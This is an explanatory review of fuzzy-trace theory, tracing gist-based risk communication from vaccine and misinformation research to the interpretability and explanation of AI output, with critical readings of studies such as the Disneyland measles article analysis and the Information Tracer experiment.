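### Vaccine articles during the Disneyland outbreak

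Sick patients may find a gamble attractive because their present state is bad, but when a child is healthy, the vaccine may look like the gamble. Reyna, Broniatowski and Edelson (2021) argue in *Viruses, Vaccines, and COVID-19* that gist can therefore lead people toward a risk or away from it, depending on whether they see the status quo as acceptable. To persuade a hesitant parent, a message has to convey that leaving a child unvaccinated is also risky.

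A measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014 spread to seven US states, Canada and Mexico, and set off a national argument about vaccine refusal. In *Effective Vaccine Communication During the Disneyland Measles Outbreak*, Broniatowski, Hilyard and Dredze (2016) examined 4,581 news articles from that period. Online workers judged whether each article contained statistics, a story or a bottom-line gist about vaccines or the diseases they prevent. The researchers then counted each article's Facebook shares.

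The best-known result is that people shared articles with a gist 2.4 times as often as articles without one. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the study, this figure applies only to articles that people shared at least once and comes from a regression on the logarithm of the number of shares. It therefore describes typical articles better than the few that spread very widely.

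*Social Media for Hypothesis Testing* (Broniatowski, 2018) reports a separate analysis of whether articles were shared at all. The odds ratios were 2.27 for a gist, 1.80 for an image and 1.33 for statistics. The ratio for stories, 1.41, was not statistically significant. If an article without a gist had a 25% chance of being shared, the same article with a gist would have about a 43% chance. Gist and statistics each made a difference, but combining them had no significant extra effect, as one would expect if people process wording and meaning in parallel.

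Ding, Carik and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models*, misdescribe the 2.4 figure as a comparison between articles with gists and articles with statistics, although an article could have both. They also write that images added nothing once gist was taken into account, but images clearly raised the odds of a first share.

In the same study, articles that were positive about both supporters and opponents of vaccination had 57.8 times as many shares as other articles with a gist. This estimate is even larger, but it deserves less weight because it comes from a subset of only 257 articles.

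The analysis adjusted for length, readability and images, but not for the size of the outlet's audience. If large news organizations were more likely to state a clear bottom line, their reach could explain part of the result. Sharing is also an imprecise measure of persuasion, since people share articles they already agree with and articles that make them angry.

Broniatowski, Hilyard and Dredze nevertheless drew up a short script for doctors. The doctor first gives the facts, including that vaccines can have side effects and that almost a third of children with measles need hospital care. The doctor then says, "So what I tell my patients is..." and ends with the gist, that any risk of measles and its complications isn't worth taking. The script combines statistics with an interpretation, consistent with the finding that both helped.

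### A model of how messages spread

Broniatowski and Reyna (2020), in *To illuminate and motivate*, developed a model of why people share what they read online. In the model, sharing depends on whether readers form a gist or only remember details, how strongly the message motivates them, how easy it is to understand, and which social values it brings to mind.

Broniatowski and Reyna tested the model on 9,845 tweets about vaccination, of which 1,388 had at least one retweet. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to represent each tweet as a mixture of 50 topics. They combined these with measures of emotion and text complexity, and recorded whether the tweet had an image or video and whether the account was verified. They first examined what predicted the number of retweets per follower among tweets with at least one retweet, and then what distinguished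 those tweets from the ones that were never retweeted.

The strongest predictor of retweets per follower was the topic that expressed the gist "vaccines cause autism". Tweets with images and tweets that hinted at a link without claiming a cause were more likely to get a first retweet but did not spread widely. Reyna and colleagues conclude that vivid material gets a message noticed and that a clear gist then makes it spread.

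This conclusion depends heavily on one topic. "Vaccines cause autism" offers a simple causal explanation, but it was also familiar and had a committed following, and either fact could account for the retweets. To guard against chance findings, Broniatowski and Reyna kept only the predictors that two different statistical methods both selected. This makes the association more credible but doesn't show which feature of the claim produced it.

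Two studies of COVID-19 tweets, both by other researchers, give the model mixed support, though neither measured gist directly. *Linguistic drivers of misinformation diffusion on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that longer and more complex tweets were more likely to be retweeted, whereas under the model easy messages should spread better. *The Association Between Dissemination and Characteristics of Pro-/Anti-COVID-19 Vaccine Messages on Twitter* used a rival theory, the elaboration likelihood model, in which people either weigh a message's arguments or respond to surface cues. It found that each extra point of concreteness raised the odds that people would share an antivaccine tweet by 16.9%, and each extra point of emotional intensity lowered them by 21.6%. The result for emotional intensity fits poorly with the idea that motivating messages spread, though emotional wording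 and motivation are not the same thing.

### True facts and false gists in the pandemic

Reyna and colleagues use the theory to explain why correcting false statements often isn't enough. Their example is a randomized trial in which advice to wear surgical masks did not significantly reduce COVID-19 infections among the people who received it. According to the trial's report, the results were inconclusive and the trial had not tested whether masks protect other people. A post that accurately stated the main result could still leave readers with the gist that "masks don't work". A fact-checker would find nothing false in the post, so Reyna and colleagues describe misinformation as a battle over the gist as well as the facts.

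Broniatowski and Reyna also separate gist from values. Someone may accept that vaccines are safe and still oppose a vaccine mandate because it restricts freedom. More evidence about safety won't change that person's mind about the mandate.

Ding and colleagues, who include Reyna but not Broniatowski, looked for gists on a much larger scale. They collected 79,680 posts from 20 Reddit communities that the site had banned for opposing COVID-19 health measures. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first to identify posts that linked a cause to an effect, then to extract the cause and effect and write a one-sentence gist. This produced 6,861 gists from posts written between May 2020 and October 2021. Human raters checked a sample of 3,100 posts and gave the gists an average of 4.5 out of 5 for conciseness.

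The method counts any statement of cause and effect as a gist, which is broader than the theory's definition. For example, it counted one writer's complaint of having felt terrible since a Pfizer shot. GPT-4 also made some extraction errors. One post asked why officials were pushing a vaccine on children when nearly all children survive infection, and GPT-4 listed the push as the cause and the survival rate as the effect.

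Ding and colleagues then used Granger tests to compare the daily number of gists with national health figures. A Granger test shows whether past values of one series improve predictions of a second series that are based on the second series' own past. The number of gists about masks helped predict COVID-19 cases five days later. The number of gists about vaccines helped predict vaccinations four days later, and vaccinations helped predict the number of gists two weeks later.

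These results don't show that the posts changed anyone's health decisions, despite the name "Granger causality". News about the pandemic could have driven both the posts and the national figures. The researchers compared five topics with five health measures in both directions, at delays of up to 14 days, and reported eight significant results. Chance alone would produce two or three at any one delay, and more when researchers can choose among delays. The correlation between vaccine gists and later vaccinations was positive (0.413), but it should have been negative if skeptical posts had been discouraging vaccination.

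### Experiments on correcting misinformation

The best evidence that gist affects sharing comes from experiments in which the researchers chose what people read. In *The role of mental representation in sharing misinformation online*, Broniatowski, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) first found, in two analyses of Facebook data, that textual signs of gist were associated with more sharing. They then ran two experiments on responses to false articles. According to the abstract, one response explained why the article was false, another stated only that it was false, and a third gave detailed facts and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

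The explanation reduced people's intentions to share the article in both experiments, and in the second it also made them less likely to endorse the false claim. George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* (2024) reports that the bare denial and the list of facts were less effective. This is a more direct test than counting shares, because the groups saw different corrections. It also suggests that patients who are refused antibiotics may need a short reason why the drug won't help them. But the experiments measured intentions to share an article, which are very different from decisions about a vaccine or a prescription.

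## From risk communication to the explanation of AI output

A doctor who refuses a request for antibiotics has to turn technical knowledge into something the patient can use. Engineers and intelligence analysts have to do the same for the people they advise, and Broniatowski worked on both cases before turning to AI.

### Space debris and aluminum tubes

Employers typically pass on retiring engineers' expertise through decision-support systems that give precise probabilities. In *Does gist drive NASA experts' design decisions?*, Marti and Broniatowski (2020) surveyed 41 NASA employees and 233 nonexperts to find out whether experts use such probabilities to decide. NASA staff are a good test because their jobs require mathematics, so a lack of numeracy wouldn't explain any reliance on gist. Broniatowski later summarized the finding by saying that engineers relied on categories, thinking in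 terms of "costly" and "costless" when deciding about cargo launches.

Marti (2018), in *How Do NASA Engineers Perceive MMOD Risks?*, reported people's numerical estimates from an earlier stage of this research. On average, NASA respondents put the chance of a puncture at 22% and the chance of losing the mission at 17%. Laypeople said 29% for both, which was also the historical figure for the International Space Station. Marti concluded that the numbers probably didn't drive people's answers. However, the NASA estimate for punctures was just below the 24% limit in the mission requirements. Some engineers may have remembered the requirement, which would be verbatim memory.

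Marti reports in *Presentation at the TMP Consortium* that laypeople who read the experts' gists made decisions similar to the experts' own, while those who received the verbatim information decided differently. This is encouraging for training new engineers, although the laypeople could have reached the same decisions without understanding the risk any better. An expert's gist already contains much of the expert's judgment, which they could simply have accepted.

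In 2019, Broniatowski applied the theory to intelligence reports for policy makers, using the example of aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. A US intelligence estimate treated the tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons program. This claim became one of the main arguments for the 2003 invasion and is now widely considered wrong. An analyst going by the rules would have noted that the tubes were 81 mm wide and that Iraq could not import tubes of that alloy wider than 75 mm. In tests, the tubes failed at 96,000 revolutions per minute or more, above the 90,000 at which a centrifuge would run. But engineers at the Department of Energy judged that tubes with so small a margin would not run reliably, and that Iraq more likely wanted them for rockets.

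Broniatowski recommends that analysts state the bottom line, take it from experts in the relevant field and connect the details to it. If experts disagree, the report should give a broader gist that covers both views, such as that the tubes could serve either purpose. But the CIA also had a simple bottom line, that the tubes were probably for centrifuges, and analysts at another agency found it very compelling. A clear gist can persuade people even when it is wrong, whether it comes from an analyst or a computer.

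### Explanation and interpretation

US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, and European data protection law refers to a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Engineers have mostly tried to meet these demands by changing the model or adding tools to it. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they also need to consider the user. Users process a model's output as they would any other number or sentence, forming a verbatim representation of it and, in parallel, a gist that depends on their background knowledge.

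In this account, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation gives the output's meaning for a decision. An explanation refers to how engineers built the system, while an interpretation refers to what the system is for. Broniatowski's own examples show the difference:

| Output | Explanation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A car's "check engine" light comes on | The car's computer detected irregular fuel flow | The car needs to go to a mechanic |
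| A model recommends rejecting a rental applicant | The model's equation put the applicant's chance of success below the cutoff | The applicant has no rental history and needs to build one |
| A model advises against an antibiotic | The symptoms, multiplied by their coefficients, gave a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection | The drug will almost certainly not help and may harm |

The antibiotic system in the last row uses logistic regression, which has the same S-shaped formula as the model of risky choice. To explain its advice, the system would list the patient's symptoms, such as fever, cough and swollen tonsils, with a coefficient for each. It would multiply each symptom's value by its coefficient, add the results, and convert the sum into a probability. A sum of −2.5, for example, corresponds to a 7.6% chance that the infection is bacterial. The explanation would leave the doctor to decide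 whether 7.6% is a lot.

The interpretation connects the result to what doctors and patients value, much like the "will not help, can hurt" message. The system would report to the doctor that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, could cause side effects and could harm others if the patient doesn't need them.

The difficult step is translating "5–10%" into "virtually no chance". Between one in twenty and one in ten such patients would have a bacterial infection, and a doctor with the "why not take a risk?" gist would see some chance of benefit. Broniatowski accepts that an expert might prescribe anyway, for instance to a patient especially prone to bacterial infections. Displaying "virtually no chance" builds part of the medical judgment into the system, so its designers need medical experts to decide where "some chance" begins.

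Other researchers use the two words differently, and many computer scientists use them interchangeably. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, calls a model interpretable if its form is simple or constrained enough that people can use it or that it matches what they know about the subject. Rudin reserves "explainable" for cases where a second model describes the first afterwards. In Broniatowski's terms, either approach could leave users without an interpretation.

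### What feature-importance tools leave out

Many of the most popular explanation tools show which features of an input mattered most to a prediction. LIME approximates a complex model with a simple one that holds only near a particular case. SHAP starts from the model's baseline prediction and shows how much each feature raised or lowered it.

LIME and SHAP can expose serious faults. In a well-known example, LIME showed that an image classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. A developer can use this to fix the classifier. Broniatowski objects that LIME describes a simpler model whose results only correlate with those of the original. It doesn't reveal how the classifier would perform on pictures without snow. SHAP has a similar limit, since its scores may not hold for other cases and nothing in them indicates when they stop applying. Users may also mistake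 a correlation for a cause. Neither tool connects the prediction to the user's goals.

Broniatowski makes a similar criticism of models that are simple enough to read directly. One such model predicted outcomes for pneumonia patients and showed a lower risk for those with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The pattern was visible in the model, but only someone with medical knowledge could see that it was misleading. Broniatowski adds that finding the flaw helps someone repair the model or decide whether to trust it, but may not help a doctor choose a treatment.

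The pneumonia case also supports providing explanations. A doctor who saw only the bottom line, "this patient is at low risk", might have sent someone with asthma home. The detail about asthma would have alerted the doctor to the mistake. People who use a system for important decisions may therefore need some access to its mechanism, even if they usually decide based on the gist.

A rival theory gives feature-importance displays a larger role. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people initially expect an AI system to judge as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given themselves. The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

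P(label | explanation) ∝ P(explanation | label) × P(label)

P(label) is the probability people assign, before seeing any explanation, to the system having chosen a given label. P(explanation | label) is the probability that they would give that explanation for that label, and it falls exponentially as the system's explanation becomes less similar to their own.

Suppose people are 70% sure that a system labeled a picture "toaster" and 30% sure that it chose "quill". They then see a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the system. On a scale from 0 to 1, the map's similarity to the area they would have marked is 0.8 for a quill and 0.3 for a toaster. If the exponential has a decay rate of 4, the map is about 7.4 times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", and their confidence in "quill" rises from 30% to 76%.

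Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 59 of which the system had misclassified. Some participants guessed the system's label without help, others guessed with a saliency map, and a separate group marked the areas they considered important. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw the maps. Versions with a less realistic measure of similarity, or a different rule for how similarity affects belief, predicted less well.

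Broniatowski makes no comparable numerical prediction about what a person will conclude from a particular explanation. If Yang and colleagues are right, ordinary users can learn from a display of the system's reasons by comparing them with their own, at least for everyday objects they can recognize. But their experiment tested whether the theory could predict people's beliefs about the system, not whether the explanations helped people make good decisions. A doctor might correctly predict that a model will advise against antibiotics and still not know whether to follow the advice.

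### Fitting the output to the user

Broniatowski argues that whether a system is interpretable depends on who is using it. A developer without medical training can use a list of coefficients to check a model but may not see what an error would mean for patients. A doctor without training in machine learning may find the same list confusing. Someone with both kinds of knowledge can often work out the meaning from the mechanism. Numeracy and need for cognition also affect how well people can use details. Broniatowski therefore advises designers to tailor output to different users, give no more detail than a decision requires, and ask experts in the field which distinctions matter. More openness doesn't always help. In one experiment Broniatowski cites, a model with only a few visible features did not improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting its errors.

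Tailoring explanations requires a way to measure what users understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) provides one for data in tables by scoring how well a group of users understands each feature. Designers could use these scores to check whether users know what "hematocrit" means before showing them how much it affected a prediction. But a user can understand every feature and still not know what the result means for a decision.

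In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) ran a pilot study to see whether users experience interpretability and explainability as different things. They recruited 86 people to try out systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Only 43 completed a test, and 38 of those also completed the personality and skills questionnaire. A factor analysis of the users' ratings produced separate but modestly correlated factors (r = 0.33) for making sense of results and for explaining how the system generated them. Two other factors concerned discovering new things and using visualizations.

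This is weak evidence for the distinction because the analysis had 39 items and only 43 people, so the factors could have changed if a few answers had been different. One item, about explaining the reasoning behind the model's predictions, belonged to both factors. The results on personality were also mixed. People who did better on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a mistaken first impression, found the output more interpretable. Need for cognition, which the researchers had also expected to matter, grouped with traits such as extraversion, and that group did not predict interpretability.

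### The experiment with three web links

Gleaves and Broniatowski then tested whether telling people what a system's numbers mean improves their judgment. In the summer of 2021, they had 205 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk use Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how links spread on social media. Each person judged whether one of three links was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. All three led to articles containing COVID-19 misinformation, so participants had to judge how the article had spread rather than whether it was true.

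The tool reported how many platforms a link had reached, how many tweets each user had posted about it on average, and what share of the tweets came from the most active 10% of users. One link was above average on all three measures and counted as "definitely coordinated". Another was above average on only one ("possibly coordinated"), and the last was above average on none ("not coordinated").

Everyone received a technical tutorial on how the tool calculated its measures. About half, chosen at random, also received a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what the measures meant, for example that a link on many platforms can reach and manipulate more people, and that most links score 1 or lower on this measure. Participants then rated their link from −3 (not coordinated) to +3 (coordinated).

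The effect of the additional section depended on the link (F = 3.74, p = 0.03, partial eta squared = 0.04). People who read it gave higher ratings to the two links with signs of coordination and a lower rating to the link without any. The section had no significant effect on ratings overall (F = 0.35, p = 0.55), as the theory predicts, since a useful interpretation should raise some ratings and lower others. But the interaction between section and link was small. Its partial eta squared means that it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The corresponding figure for the difference between links was 24%.

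People who read the additional section did not significantly distinguish the "possibly coordinated" link from the "definitely coordinated" one. Gleaves and Broniatowski see this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, because both links show some sign of coordination and the third shows none. But someone deciding whether to remove a post or accuse its author needs to tell a possible campaign from a definite one.

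The gist group's tutorial was also longer, and the researchers couldn't track how long people spent reading. They point out that fatigue can't explain why the other group did worse, since that group had less to read. However, the additional section also explained why each measure matters, which the technical tutorial did not. The experiment shows that this information helped, but not that a gist works better than the same information in a more detailed form. A fairer comparison would give both groups the reasons and vary only how they were expressed.

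The experiment used only one link of each kind, with about 34 people in each combination of link and tutorial, so some of the result could come from the particular articles. The "correct" answers came from the tool's own measures, not from independent evidence of a campaign, so the experiment tested whether people could use the measures as the designers intended. If the measures had been misleading, the same tutorial could have made people's judgments worse.

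### Gist from a conversational assistant

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which compared gist and verbatim summaries of the same kind of material. Participants chose between two options, revealing one piece of information at a time and taking notes. SERA, an assistant that Quan and Chin built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, summarized the notes on request. One group received gist summaries, which conveyed the essential meaning, and another received verbatim summaries, which kept the details. A control group had no assistant.

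Quan and Chin also varied the order of the information. One version put the most important items first. Another put a few moderately important items early and the most important ones later, so people who stopped too soon missed them. The third used a random order.

They ran the experiment twice, with 54 people each time. In the preliminary study, SERA improved accuracy, mainly when the order was random, but the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly. In the main study, they used invented scenarios, so that prior knowledge couldn't help, and deducted three points for each item a participant revealed. SERA again improved accuracy. Gist summaries were no better than verbatim ones overall, but they were significantly better when the order was random. People were also more confident about the information when they received gist summaries.

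There is only poor evidence that gist helps people recognize when they have seen enough, which was one reason to expect it to be useful. In the main study, 44.4% of the gist group and 41.7% of the verbatim group stopped within the range that Quan and Chin considered best, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.88). People with SERA also revealed about nine more items than the control group, despite the cost. The advantage under random ordering is more promising, but it appeared in only one of the two studies, with roughly 18 people in each group.

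### Measuring interpretability and explainability

Most of this research relies on users' own reports, which can be wrong. Someone may agree with "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying" and still have misunderstood them. In their study of antibiotic advice, Broniatowski and colleagues plan to combine three measures: users' ratings of interpretability and explainability, whether their decisions agree with the model's, and whether they endorse particular gists about the case. People answer the items within each rating scale consistently (reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.94 out of 1), but this doesn't show that the two scales measure different things or that users have understood the output correctly.

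The design addresses some of the weaknesses of the 2024 experiment. Doctors and medical students will judge eight hypothetical patients. The cases vary in what medical guidelines recommend, what a doctor relying on gist would do and what the model advises, so the model will sometimes be wrong. Participants will receive a technical description of one of two models, a gist written from a computer science perspective, a gist written from a clinical perspective, or no model. The researchers expect experienced doctors to rely on their own gist, and people with a weaker grasp of the gist to follow the model even when it is wrong.

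The researchers also propose that people will agree with a model more often when it is interpretable and explainable, but that expectation makes agreement a problematic measure. If a doctor rejected a bad recommendation because she understood it, her disagreement would count as evidence that the model was hard to interpret. Agreement is a useful measure only if the analysis separates good recommendations from bad ones.

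### Do AI systems use gist?

In 2021, Broniatowski wrote that algorithms are "verbatim by their very nature", because they follow exact rules, whereas people bring goals and background knowledge to a decision. People working with algorithms could therefore combine the strengths of both. The presentation by Broniatowski and colleagues, including Reyna, posted in 2025, likewise describes computational systems as "verbatim information processors".

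The claim no longer accurately describes what AI systems can produce. Language models wrote both SERA's gist summaries and the gists that Ding and colleagues drew from Reddit posts. The models make mistakes, but people also extract the wrong gist.

The claim could instead be about how the systems work internally. Broniatowski acknowledged in 2021 that deep neural networks form several representations of their data, some of them abstract, but he objected that networks build the abstract representations from the concrete ones, whereas people encode meaning and wording in parallel. Networks do differ in this way from fuzzy-trace theory's account of human memory, but their abstract representations might still do the job of a gist, which is to capture what matters for a decision. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Quan and Chin examined the internal workings of their language models, so their results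 don't show whether the models represent meaning as people do.

Broniatowski also argued that programs can't usually learn people's values and goals directly from data, and that designers have to ask people for them. A user can now state those goals to a language model in ordinary words. This bears on whether computers could connect model output to the right gist automatically or experts would have to do it, a question Broniatowski left open in 2021. A language model could turn the antibiotic system's "5–10%" into a sentence for a doctor, but medical experts would still need to check whether "virtually no chance" was the right way to put it.
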